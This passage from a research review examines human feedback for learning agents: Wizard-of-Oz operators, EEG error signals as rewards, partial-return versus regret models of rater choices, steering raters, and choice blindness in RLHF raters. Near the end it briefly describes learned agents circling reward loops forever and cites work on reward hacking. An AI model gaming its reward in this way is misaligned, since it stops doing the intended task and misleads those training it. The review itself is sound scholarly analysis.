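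Operators also vary. Pettersson and Wik point out that an operator may tire during a session or behave differently in the next one, and that two operators may differ from each other. In one study they review, operators developed different styles despite identical instructions and training. Using several operators keeps the results from depending on one person's habits, but researchers then need more sessions to separate each operator's habits from the effect under study. Torubarova and colleagues had only five operators, too few to say much about the differences between them, and analyzed the operators' experiences mainly through interviews.

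An operator who knows the hypothesis can distort the results without meaning to. Suppose the researchers expect people to frown at a robot that ignores them. The operator may wait until the participant is facing the camera before triggering the failure, or let the silence last a little longer when no frown appears. The box-dropping experiment left less room for this because the movements were programmed and the experimenter controlled only when they began. A computer could also choose the time of each error at random and record how far the operator departed from it. Ideally, the person running the rest of the conversation would not know which condition the participant was in.

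Causing failures on purpose can also be unpleasant for the operator. Rea, Geiskkovitch and Young argue in *Wizard of Awwws* that operators can suffer when a protocol makes them antagonize, deceive or argue with participants. The main concern is the operators' well-being, but an operator who comes to dread a scripted insult may also deliver it less convincingly by the end of the day.

### Language models as operators

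Unlike a human operator, a language model doesn't get tired and can run many conversations at once. *On LLM Wizards* (Fang, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) explored whether one could take over the operator's role in studies of a chatbot that tries to persuade people, for example to buy an electric car or give to charity. It recommends having the model talk first to simulated participants, so that researchers can find and fix its faults cheaply, and only then to people.

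In the first stage, the researchers had GPT-4 play both sides of 131 conversations of 25 messages each. They varied the topic, the instructions, the simulated person's background and the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's wording is. They checked the messages automatically for toxicity, emotional tone, readability and repetition. Toxicity averaged 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tone was consistently positive whatever the simulated person's background. But messages grew more alike as the conversations went on, and some conversations went off track.

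Some of these faults probably come from having two models talk to each other, since a real person would likely change the subject or object to the repetition. GPT-4 is also an old model now. The checks are still useful, but they measure general qualities of the text and could miss a factual error in a polite, readable message.

*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) also compared a language model with a script, each controlling a robot that gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. It reports no significant difference in usability, though ratings of perceived confidence were higher with the model. Some participants criticized the model's inappropriate answers and long delays, while others found the script repetitive. One participant wondered whether a delay was the robot's fault or their own, which shows that an unplanned pause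 can make people judge themselves instead of the robot.

Besides giving a few inappropriate answers, a model that improvises behaves differently with each participant, so the experimenter can't directly compare their reactions. Its errors come at unplanned times, and someone has to find and label them afterward, as the coders did for the ERR@HRI conversations. The model also responds to what each participant says. If a participant complains and the model apologizes, the complaint has changed the behavior that the participant will judge next. This brings back the main problem with live learners, even if the model's parameters never change.

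Researchers can keep more control by using a language model before the session instead of during it. For their two button-based conditions, Torubarova and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the robot's arguments and Gemini add gestures, then revised both by hand and turned them into buttons. An experimenter who wants the robot to fail can prepare faulty lines this way, check that each contains only the intended mistake and give every participant the same ones.

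## Brain responses to planned mistakes

Some people notice a robot's mistake without visibly reacting, but their brain activity may still show that they noticed. Researchers usually record this activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They look for the error-related potential, a brief change in voltage shortly after a person makes or sees a mistake.

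The review *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes the usual shape of the brain's error signal when a computer misreads a person's command. Compared with the response to a correct action, the voltage rises after about 200 milliseconds, dips at about 250 and rises further at about 320. The timing varies between tasks, but the shape is similar. People also produce the signal when they only watch a machine, though it tends to be weaker than when they control one.

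The brain response to a planned mistake could reflect that the action was wrong or only that it was unexpected. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite growing evidence that it occurs when an outcome differs from what a person expected, which resembles the advantage reading of praise. Planned mistakes are usually rare, so their rarity alone might explain the response. Two studies tested this by raising the error rate to 40 and 50 percent. At 50 percent, mistakes are as common as correct actions, yet the responses kept their shape, though they became smaller. Whether an action is a mistake and how rare it is both seem to matter. An agent scripted to err 80 percent of the time would separate these two effects better, because its correct actions would be the unexpected ones.

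### A calibration session

The brain's response to a single mistake is hard to distinguish from other brain activity, so a program has to learn to recognize it from labeled examples. A scripted agent supplies the labels. For example, a cursor might move on a grid toward a target that the participant can see. The script moves it the right way on 80 percent of moves and the wrong way on 20 percent, in random order. The participant sits still and silently judges each move. The computer saves about one second of EEG after each move and uses the script to label it "correct" or "error".

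After a few hundred moves, the researchers use these examples to train a decoder, a classifier that estimates from each new response the probability that the person has just seen an error. They choose a threshold above which this probability counts as a detection. A learning agent then replaces the scripted one, and the decoder's output becomes part of the new agent's reward. For example, the agent might lose a point after each detected error.

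In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) write that planned error rates are commonly 20 to 30 percent because these rates have produced brain responses that are easier to distinguish. A higher rate would supply examples of errors faster, but the response to each error would probably be weaker.

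*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* describes an experiment in which people controlled a robot. The researchers used the first eight blocks of trials to train the decoder and set its threshold, and the last four to test it. They counted false alarms but hid them from participants so that the session would run smoothly. This kept false alarms from disturbing the test, but a deployed robot that stopped for no reason would be making a new mistake, and its user's brain might respond to that too.

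### How often an alarm is right

The value of an alarm depends on how often the agent errs. Let e be the agent's error rate, h the share of errors that the decoder detects, and f the share of correct moves that it mistakes for errors. The share of alarms that are real is then

eh / (eh + (1 − e)f).

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports average rates of h = 0.73 and f = 0.30 for a maze game. The table applies these rates to 1,000 moves by agents of different skill.

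| Agent's error rate | Errors detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 584 | 60 | 91% |
| 50% | 365 | 150 | 71% |
| 20% | 146 | 240 | 38% |
| 5% | about 37 | 285 | 11% |

When the scripted agent errs 20 percent of the time, most alarms are false. Alarms are more reliable for a deployed beginner agent that errs 80 percent of the time, and much less reliable for a skilled one that errs only 5 percent of the time. If the skilled agent undid every move that set off an alarm, it would undo 285 correct moves and 37 wrong ones.

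A learning agent can tolerate false alarms better because it can average over many tries. If each alarm subtracts a point, a wrong move loses 0.73 points on average and a correct one loses 0.30, whatever the agent's error rate. After about nine tries of each, the difference is twice its standard error. This works only if people's responses are independent and the alarm rates for wrong and correct moves (h and f) stay the same as the agent improves.

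Some evidence suggests that they do stay similar. In the three experiments of *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, devices started out moving at random and learned from decoded brain responses. The decoders averaged 72 to 74 percent accuracy, which did not change detectably as the devices' error rates fell. However, overall accuracy could stay the same while h fell and f improved.

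The probability p also depends on the script's error rate. If a decoder was trained with 20 percent errors, a designer can adjust its output for an agent with error rate e by multiplying the odds of an error by [e / (1 − e)] / [0.2 / 0.8]. A response with p = 0.5 under the script then has a 17 percent probability of indicating a real error if the agent errs 5 percent of the time, and a 94 percent probability if it errs 80 percent of the time. This correction requires an estimate of e, which designers may not have while the agent is learning.

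Accuracy is also a poor measure of a decoder when errors are rare. *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface(BCI) Based on Error-Related Potentials* reports an average accuracy of 96.7 percent, but the decoders detected only 69 percent of errors. One participant's decoder detected none and still had an accuracy of 97.7 percent.

### Three games and one decoder

Xu and colleagues tested whether a decoder calibrated on one game would work on another. This matters because writing a script requires knowing which moves are correct, and a designer who already knows that for the real task has less need of human feedback.

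Five people watched a program play three simple games, making a move every 1.5 seconds. In Wobble, a cursor moved left or right toward a nearby target. In Catch, a cart moved sideways to catch a falling egg. In Maze, the program looked for a route to a fixed target. The table gives the decoders' AUC, which would be 0.5 if they were guessing.

| Game used for testing | Trained on the same game | Trained on another game |
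|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 0.81 from Catch, 0.69 from Wobble |
| Catch | 0.83 | 0.79 from Maze |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 0.68 from Maze |

The decoder trained on Catch lost fairly little performance when it was applied to Maze. This supports the idea that the brain responds similarly to errors in different tasks, at least for people who sit still and watch objects move on a grid.

Xu and colleagues also used the responses to train an agent in the maze. One method used a response to every move during learning, about 2,070 per run. In another, they collected responses to 10 or 20 pre-generated routes, used them to learn an extra reward, and then trained the agent without further responses. With 20 routes, this took about 506 responses, 76 percent fewer than the first method. The agent learned about 2.25 times as fast as one without human feedback. The pre-generated routes are in effect another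 script, but the designer doesn't need to label the moves.

A session of less than 15 minutes at 1.5 seconds per move yields at most 600 responses, so the runs that needed 2,000 probably reused recordings. The number of participants is unclear, since the paper describes five but lists maze accuracy for twelve.

The researchers argue that brain signals are more accurate than deliberate labels too. Online workers who pressed keys to judge a maze agent at the same speed correctly labeled 74 percent of its correct moves and 53 percent of its errors, even after the researchers removed those who had answered less than half the time. But these workers were not the people whose brain signals were recorded, their setting was less controlled, and missed key presses seem to have lowered their scores. A fairer test would collect brain signals and key presses from the same people.

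The decoder was right for 77 percent of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72 percent of errors in which it wrongly stayed put. Xu and colleagues suggest that some errors matter more to people, but a moving object is also easier to notice than one that blinks in place, so visibility could explain the difference equally well.

### Robot arms and recorded brains

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Besides rewards for success and penalties for collisions, the arm received a reward of 1 − p from a brain-signal decoder at each step. Late in training, it succeeded in 39 percent of test runs. An arm trained without the brain signal never succeeded, and one trained with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54 percent.

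However, the EEG came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people had watched a different robot, not this arm. The researchers replayed it to the decoder but do not explain how they matched each recorded response to the simulated arm's moves. If they replayed an error response whenever the arm made a bad move, the experiment tested whether the arm could learn from a rule about bad moves after the decoder had added noise. If they did not match the responses to the moves, the feedback contained no information about the arm, and any benefit must have had another cause.

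It is also unclear how much weight the signal should have. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with the formula

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p).

The arm succeeded in 22 percent of runs without the brain signal, 37 percent with α = 0.3 and 14 percent with α = 0.5. The researchers suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious. But in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a thesis based on the earlier version, Kim (2025) found that the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The experiments used different reward formulas and amounts of training, and results varied widely between runs, so neither 0.3 nor 0.7 is a reliable guide for other tasks.

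### Watching blood flow instead

EEG can show a response to a single move, but body movement easily disturbs the signal. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines infrared light through the forehead to track changes in blood flow. Movement disturbs this signal less, but it lags by five to seven seconds, so the method is better suited to judging a stretch of behavior than a single step.

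Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a bird flying between pipes. In the watching sessions, the agent started each episode playing well and could switch at random to playing badly for the rest of the episode. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account, gives the probability of switching as about 0.3. The researchers labeled everything after the switch as suboptimal or worst-case. For a finer measure, they compared each action with those of ten near-optimal policies, so that an unusual but good route would not automatically count as a mistake.

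They scored their classifiers with F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are right. F1 averaged 0.67 for two levels of performance and 0.46 for three, compared with 0.50 and 0.33 for guessing. On people whose data the classifiers had not seen, the published scores average 0.49 and 0.29, no better than guessing. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores to about 0.55 and 0.41.

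The results for people whose data the classifiers had trained on may be too optimistic. The classifiers read windows of five to seven seconds that started only one or two seconds apart, so neighboring windows shared most of their data. If the researchers divided windows between training and testing at random, the classifiers were tested on near-copies of their training examples. In the watching sessions, the script also always put bad play after good play within an episode, so a decoder could partly be detecting boredom or the passage of time. An agent that sometimes started badly and then recovered would distinguish these effects from a response to the mistakes.

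### Learning the goal and the signal together

Calibration can take up to 40 minutes, during which the person gets nothing useful done. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) proposed a method that doesn't need it. The agent starts without knowing the person's goal or which brain responses mean "error", and infers both from how consistent the responses are.

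One example uses a T-shaped path with a possible goal at each end of the bar. The person gives two signals, X and Y, whose meanings are unknown.

| Move | Signal | Meaning if the goal is on the left | Meaning if the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | X | Correct | Error |
| Right along the bar | Y | Error | Correct |
| Up the stem | X | Correct | Correct |
| Down the stem | Y | Error | Error |

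If the agent only moves along the bar, X could mean "correct" with the goal on the left or "error" with the goal on the right. If it only moves along the stem, it learns what X and Y mean but not where the goal is. If it makes all four moves, only a goal on the left gives each signal a single meaning.

Real brain responses vary, so the method uses probabilities. For each candidate goal g, it labels the past responses as that goal implies and trains a separate decoder on them. It then checks how well each response fits the others with the same label. In a simplified form used in the later live experiment, the score is

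score(g) = Π_i Σ_l p(e_i | l, g, D_−i) × p(l | s_i, a_i, g).

Here e_i is the response to action a_i in situation s_i, l is "correct" or "error", and D_−i is all the data except response i. The last factor is the probability of each label if g is the goal. In Grizou and colleagues' tests, this factor included a 10 percent chance that the person misjudged a move. If g is the wrong goal, each label contains a mix of both kinds of response, so the decoder for that goal predicts the responses poorly.

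The agent chooses moves that help distinguish between the remaining interpretations. It compares goals in pairs and accepts a goal when that goal has at least 90 percent of the pair's combined score against every rival. It can then label all the earlier responses and use them to find the next goal faster.

Grizou and colleagues tested this on recorded EEG with 25 possible targets, and the first target the method chose was always correct. Even with the clearest recordings, decoders calibrated on 200 to 400 moves chose correctly in only about three-quarters of runs. However, those decoders were at a disadvantage because they stopped learning after calibration.

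Iturrate and colleagues then ran the method live with eight people, who each watched 500 moves. For comparison, they simulated ordinary calibration using the same recordings.

| Average per person | No calibration, live | Calibration, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Moves until the first target | 165 | 306 |
| Correct targets reached | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets reached | 1.5 | 0.1 |

People reached more targets without calibration, but about 18 percent of those were wrong, compared with 2 or 3 percent in the simulation. Results also varied a lot between people, with one reaching 16 correct targets and two wrong ones, and another reaching two of each.

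### When a script is worth its cost

The method needs a finite list of goals that includes the right one, and a person who keeps the same goal and judges moves consistently. The person's brain responses to errors must also differ enough from their responses to correct moves for the two to be told apart. In simulations with artificial signals, the agent could not settle on a goal within 500 moves when a calibrated classifier would have identified less than 60 percent of the responses correctly.

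Some goals are also mirror images of each other, like the ends of the T's bar. Iturrate and colleagues partly handled this with a special "goal reached" action, which is correct only at the target. They also gave extra weight to interpretations of the signals in which error responses were stronger on average, as earlier research suggested they should be. The live system therefore had some information about what the signals meant built in from the start.

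A script is worth using when a wrong goal would have serious consequences or the possible goals can't be listed. It can also help people whose responses are hard to decode. For three of the eight participants, decoders trained on the method's own labels were noticeably less accurate than decoders trained on the true labels. Iturrate and colleagues suggest starting with a few minutes of ordinary calibration and letting the method adapt from there.

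Researchers also need a scripted agent to test the method's feedback model, which assumes that people judge each move by whether it is the best way to the goal. If the brain response instead depends on what the person expects, a mistake may stop producing that response after several repetitions. The agent could repeat the same mistake until the participant expected it, while the experimenter checked whether the decoder still detected the response.

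## Choosing between two driving clips when the score is known

Researchers can ask people to choose between two short clips from a game with known scoring, which tests more directly whether people judge behavior against the best way to the goal. Knox and colleagues did this with a delivery game in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They knew the score for every event and could calculate the best continuation from every square, so they could compare people's choices with the predictions of rival feedback models.

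In the game, a van drives on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns $50 for reaching the destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the trip. Any other move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. Landing on a coin gives $1 back every time, and landing on a roadblock costs another $1. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to recognize but the best route to be hard to find, as in many real tasks. After practicing, participants watched pairs of clips, each up to three moves long, and for each pair chose the left clip, the right clip, "same" or "can't tell".

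### Two ways to score a clip

Most research on learning from preferences assumes that people choose by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people choose by regret instead. In a game without chance,

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the highest score the van could still get from square s. The bracket is the best total still possible after the clip's moves, so regret is what those moves have cost compared with perfect driving. Unlike the advantage, regret compares an action with the best the agent could have done, so the agent's past makes no difference.

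Both models use the same rule to turn scores into choices:

P(clip 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u₁ − u₂))).

Here u is a clip's partial return in one model and its negated regret in the other. The constant k sets how consistently people choose the clip with the higher u.

Suppose both clips start six moves from the destination on ordinary road, with a single coin on the square behind the van. The best score from there is 45, since the first five moves cost $1 each and the last earns $50.

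| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Onto the coin, back, onto the coin again | Three moves toward the destination |
| Partial return | 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| V* at the end of the clip | 44 | 48 |
| Best total still possible | 43 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 43 = 2 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

With k = 1, the partial-return model predicts that 88 percent of people will choose clip A, while the regret model predicts that 88 percent will choose clip B.

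The models can disagree only because the clips stop before the trip ends. If two clips start on the same square and both continue to the end of a trip, the one with the higher partial return also has the lower regret, because nothing follows either clip. To avoid the disagreement, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people's preferences between whole trajectories instead of short segments. But this makes it harder for a learning program to determine which moves made one trajectory better.

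### What fifty people chose

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Mechanical Turk. They removed 58 for poor answers to questions about the rules and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 usable choices.

The researchers measured fit by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made. A lower loss means a better fit. The last column shows the loss as a typical probability (the geometric mean of p).

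| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three separately weighted parts | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fit better than partial return, but neither predicted individual choices well. This is partly because some people answered "same", which these models can't predict with a probability above one half. The researchers also picked many pairs because the models disagreed on them. This made the comparison more sensitive, but the losses don't show how much the choice of model would matter for ordinary pairs.

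A simpler test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with correlations of about 0.3. They would show no such tendency if they chose by partial return alone.

The model in the last row has a separate weight for each part of the regret formula. If the weight on partial return is 1, the regret model has weights of −1 on the value of the starting square and +1 on the value of the final one. The best-fitting weights were −0.53 and +0.94. Participants therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way. They gave the value of its starting position only about half the weight it has in the regret model, so they penalized a van somewhat less than that model does for wasting a good position.

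How the researchers taught and selected participants may have favored regret. They told participants that the goal was the best financial result for the vehicle, which encourages people to think about the rest of the trip. Two of the seven comprehension questions asked whether hitting a roadblock or entering a brick area is ever a good choice, and the correct answer was yes. Someone who looked only at immediate costs might well answer no. But a person could miss both questions and still pass, so this filter probably had a small effect.

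Knox and colleagues also used people's choices to learn reward functions, and partial return had a more basic problem there. Suppose every move earned $2 more. An ordinary move would then earn $1 instead of costing $1, and the van would do best by never arriving. But the partial return of every three-move clip would rise by $6, so choices based on partial return would stay the same. We therefore can't tell from those choices whether the van should finish its trip, unless some clips end early.

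With the first batch of pairs, the partial-return model always produced driving that was worse than random. The researchers then added pairs in which one clip ended before the other. With 181 or more choices from the combined data, both models always led to nearly perfect driving. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model.

### The best route or the likely one

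The regret model assumes that people can tell good driving from bad, which in this game requires some idea of the best route. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people may not know the best policy, so they can't meaningfully estimate how far a clip falls short of it. They propose that people judge a clip by adding its rewards to a rough guess of how well the agent they are watching will do next. In the example above, someone who has just watched the van drive back and forth over a coin might expect it to continue, and so rate clip A even lower.

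In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) similarly propose that choices depend on what the person believes will happen after the clip. They show that a learning system can still infer the person's goals, whatever those beliefs are.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides some evidence that people's beliefs about a car's abilities affect which driving clips they prefer. Participants chose between 15 pairs of self-driving clips, and changing their beliefs about the car beforehand changed their choices. This is hard to explain if people compare each clip with perfect driving, unless they take "perfect" to mean the best that this car can manage.

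Knox and colleagues' data don't establish whether people compare clips with the best possible driving or with the van's usual driving, because participants saw too little of the van to learn how it usually drove. An experimenter could test this by showing people several good or bad trips by the same van before the clips, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their dogs. If people compare clips with the best possible driving, the earlier trips should not affect their choices.

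### Steering people toward one model

Researchers can try to make people fit a preference model instead of looking for the model that best describes them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this by showing people the relevant number, training them to use it, or rewording the question. They then retested the training in a new game and the rewording in a version of the delivery game that involved chance.

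For each model, the table gives the percentage of choices in which people picked the clip that the model scored higher. "Expected outcome" is a third model, explained below.

| Method | Target model | People (steered / control) | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
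| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, with chance | Expected outcome | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
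| Rewording, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing the number had a large effect on both groups. The screen displayed each clip's partial return as its "score", or its regret as its "opportunity cost". Nobody told participants to use these numbers, though their presence was a strong hint. The method can't work in practice, because anyone who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward function.

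In training, participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus V* at the end of the clip. Both clips in a pair started on the same square, so the clip with the higher final score also had the lower regret. Participants practiced on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. The researchers also told them what not to consider. For example, they told the partial-return group not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to score more later.

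Training raised the accuracy of the partial-return model by 22 percentage points and that of the regret model by 7. But the researchers also changed the final question. They asked the control group which path it preferred and the partial-return group which path had "the highest score so far". People can answer the second question correctly by adding up the score, whether or not they prefer that path, so these results partly measure how well people had learned to do the calculation.

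The participants' own opinions support this interpretation. Afterward, they rated how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, so the partial-return group had followed a rule it often disagreed with.

Better conformity also did not always lead to better learning. Reward functions learned from the partial-return group's choices often led to poor driving, even when the learning program used the partial-return model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the data again contained too few clips that ended early. The results improved when they added 50 artificial choices involving such clips.

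### Where steering failed

Before relying on training, developers would need to know that it carries over to tasks whose rewards they don't know. The researchers trained people on the delivery game, then had them judge clips from a task with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. People who had learned to use partial return kept using it. The choices of those who had learned to use regret showed no detectable difference from the control group's when measured with the regret model.

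Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame mental effort. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2, where 1 means "very easy"), though 2.4 is still on the easy side. The regret group also felt less able to estimate its number (4.6 against 6.0). The researchers note that the control group already fit the regret model fairly well, which left less to gain. The regret group may have gone back to judging by eye and done about as well as people who had never learned the calculation. The researchers suggest teaching regret as an intuition in future, which would test this explanation.

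Rewording the question was the easiest method and the least reliable. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices toward partial return by about 10 points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no detectable effect.

In the version with chance, the map had tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good decision when the van is far from its destination, but the van may come out even farther away. This bad luck counts against the van under the expected-outcome model, which scores where the van ended up, but not under the regret model, which scores the decision. Neither reworded question significantly shifted people's choices toward the model it was meant to favor. The question meant to favor expected outcomes ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead made choices fit the regret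 model significantly better by the loss measure. With so many comparisons, this could be a chance result.

Most of these groups were also very small. Ten people making 50 choices each provide about 500 choices, and the statistical tests treated each one as separate evidence. If individuals' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 7-point increase from regret training could then easily be due to who was in each group, while the 22-point increase from partial-return training could not.

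### One interface at a time

These results make the original finding harder to interpret. If a few lessons and a new question can lead people to choose by partial return, then the regret model's fit in 2022 depended on the lessons people had received and the question they answered, and is not a fixed property of human preference.

The control groups show, though, that the finding doesn't depend on every detail of the interface. In all four experiments without chance, the regret model predicted the control group's choices better than the partial-return model did, by 7 to 15 points. The most informative control group is probably the one in the first training experiment, which had practiced with the partial return on the screen and had never been told about regret. The regret model still predicted 68.8 percent of its choices, compared with 53.7 percent for the partial-return model. All these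 groups had played similar grid games and learned that the goal was a high final score, so it is less clear how people without that training would choose.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that steering does not change what people value. They think a person has an underlying reward function, and training changes only how the person uses it to choose between clips. They compare this with designing a good survey. If the learning program assumes that people choose by partial return, it helps if they do.

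The researchers also consider whether the training simply taught people the game's rewards better. If it had, they argue, one trained group's choices should have fit both models better than any other group's did. Instead, each model best fit the group trained to follow it, so better understanding can't be the whole explanation. Other data suggest that it played a part, though. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed only 1 of 11 people from the regret group for failing the checks, compared with 9 of 19 from each of the other two groups. Regret training may have helped people understand the game or pay attention. The unequal losses also mean that the groups were no longer strictly comparable, despite random assignment.

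The experiments can't show whether people's values stayed the same, because the researchers supplied the values. Everyone learned that a coin was worth $1, and nobody measured whether they came to care more or less about coins. Complete trips would be a good test, since both models predict the same choice between two complete trips from the same starting square. If training changes only how people express their values, the partial-return and regret groups should make the same choices between complete trips. If the partial-return group began to favor trips with more coins and lower final scores, either its values changed too or it was applying its rule out of habit. Letting people drive the van themselves afterward could help separate these explanations.

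This test would be more informative in a task where people have their own goals, such as choosing how cautiously a car should drive. The researchers could record people's choices between complete trips before and after training, and again a week later.

### Single answers and long conversations

Developers usually train language models on comparisons between two single answers to the same prompt. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, treat each answer as a clip with one move. Let x be the prompt and y₁ and y₂ the answers. The two models then compare

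- r(x, y₁) with r(x, y₂) under partial return,
- Q*(x, y₁) with Q*(x, y₂) under regret.

Here r is the immediate reward, and Q* also includes the value of the best possible continuation of the conversation. V* cancels because both answers follow the same prompt. In either case, the developers fit one number to each prompt and answer, using the same formula and data, so they can run the program without deciding whether that number is r or Q*.

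A system that simply picks the highest-scoring answer ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is an immediate reward, but not if the score is Q* or the corresponding advantage, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account. Knox and colleagues prefer the second interpretation because it makes sense of what developers already do.

The delivery-game results therefore don't suggest that this kind of training uses the wrong formula, but they may still matter for how raters choose. Suppose one answer guesses what the user wants and another asks a clarifying question. A rater who considers only immediate usefulness may prefer the guess, while one who thinks about the next few turns may prefer the question. The wording of the instructions could influence how far ahead raters think, but neither study tested this with language models.

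*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a stable preference. Collecting more ratings reduces noise but wouldn't remove a shift that the instructions caused in every rater.

The choice of formula matters more when people compare stretches of several turns, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe is not yet common in training. Knox and colleagues used simulated choices in small grid worlds to test what happens when people choose by regret but the learning program assumes they choose by partial return. The program then learns roughly how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that as the reward. This often works well because the best action in each situation still gets the highest reward.

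Small errors can cause trouble, however. If the learned numbers around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent gets the most reward by circling forever, as Ho and colleagues' dogs could for praise. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will always try to finish, even in a task where it should continue. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, using the learned numbers as rewards performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75.

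## Raters shown the answer they did not choose

Training a language model on people's choices between answers assumes that each choice expresses a preference the person holds. Wu (2026) tested this assumption in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice, but on four trials each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They did not point out the switch in 91 percent of cases. The ground truth is the rater's own choice, which the computer recorded before the switch.

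### Stockings, faces and chatbot answers

The method comes from psychology. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked which they found more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 percent of these swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found it even in moral opinions. They secretly reversed two of each person's answers on a paper survey, and 69 percent of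 people missed at least one reversal.

Wu recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and asked each of them to choose the better of two short answers 20 times. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic built for training chatbots. After ten of the choices, participants had to write an explanation on a page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four of those ten times, the page showed the answer they had not chosen.

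A swap counted as detected only if the person stated in the explanation that the answer on the page was not the one they had chosen. Criticizing the answer was not enough. Two language models applied this rule separately and agreed on every case. They found 18 detections in 200 swaps, so 91.0 percent went undetected (95 percent confidence interval, 86.2 to 94.2). Other language models, with some manual checking, judged which answer each explanation described.

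| What the explanation described | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer shown on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

Only 42 explanations clearly defended the wrong answer. In one, the participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer saying that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

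Wu takes the 69 explanations that described the original answer as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that these people wrote their reasons without rereading the page. They would then have missed the mistake on the page while still remembering which answer they preferred and why.

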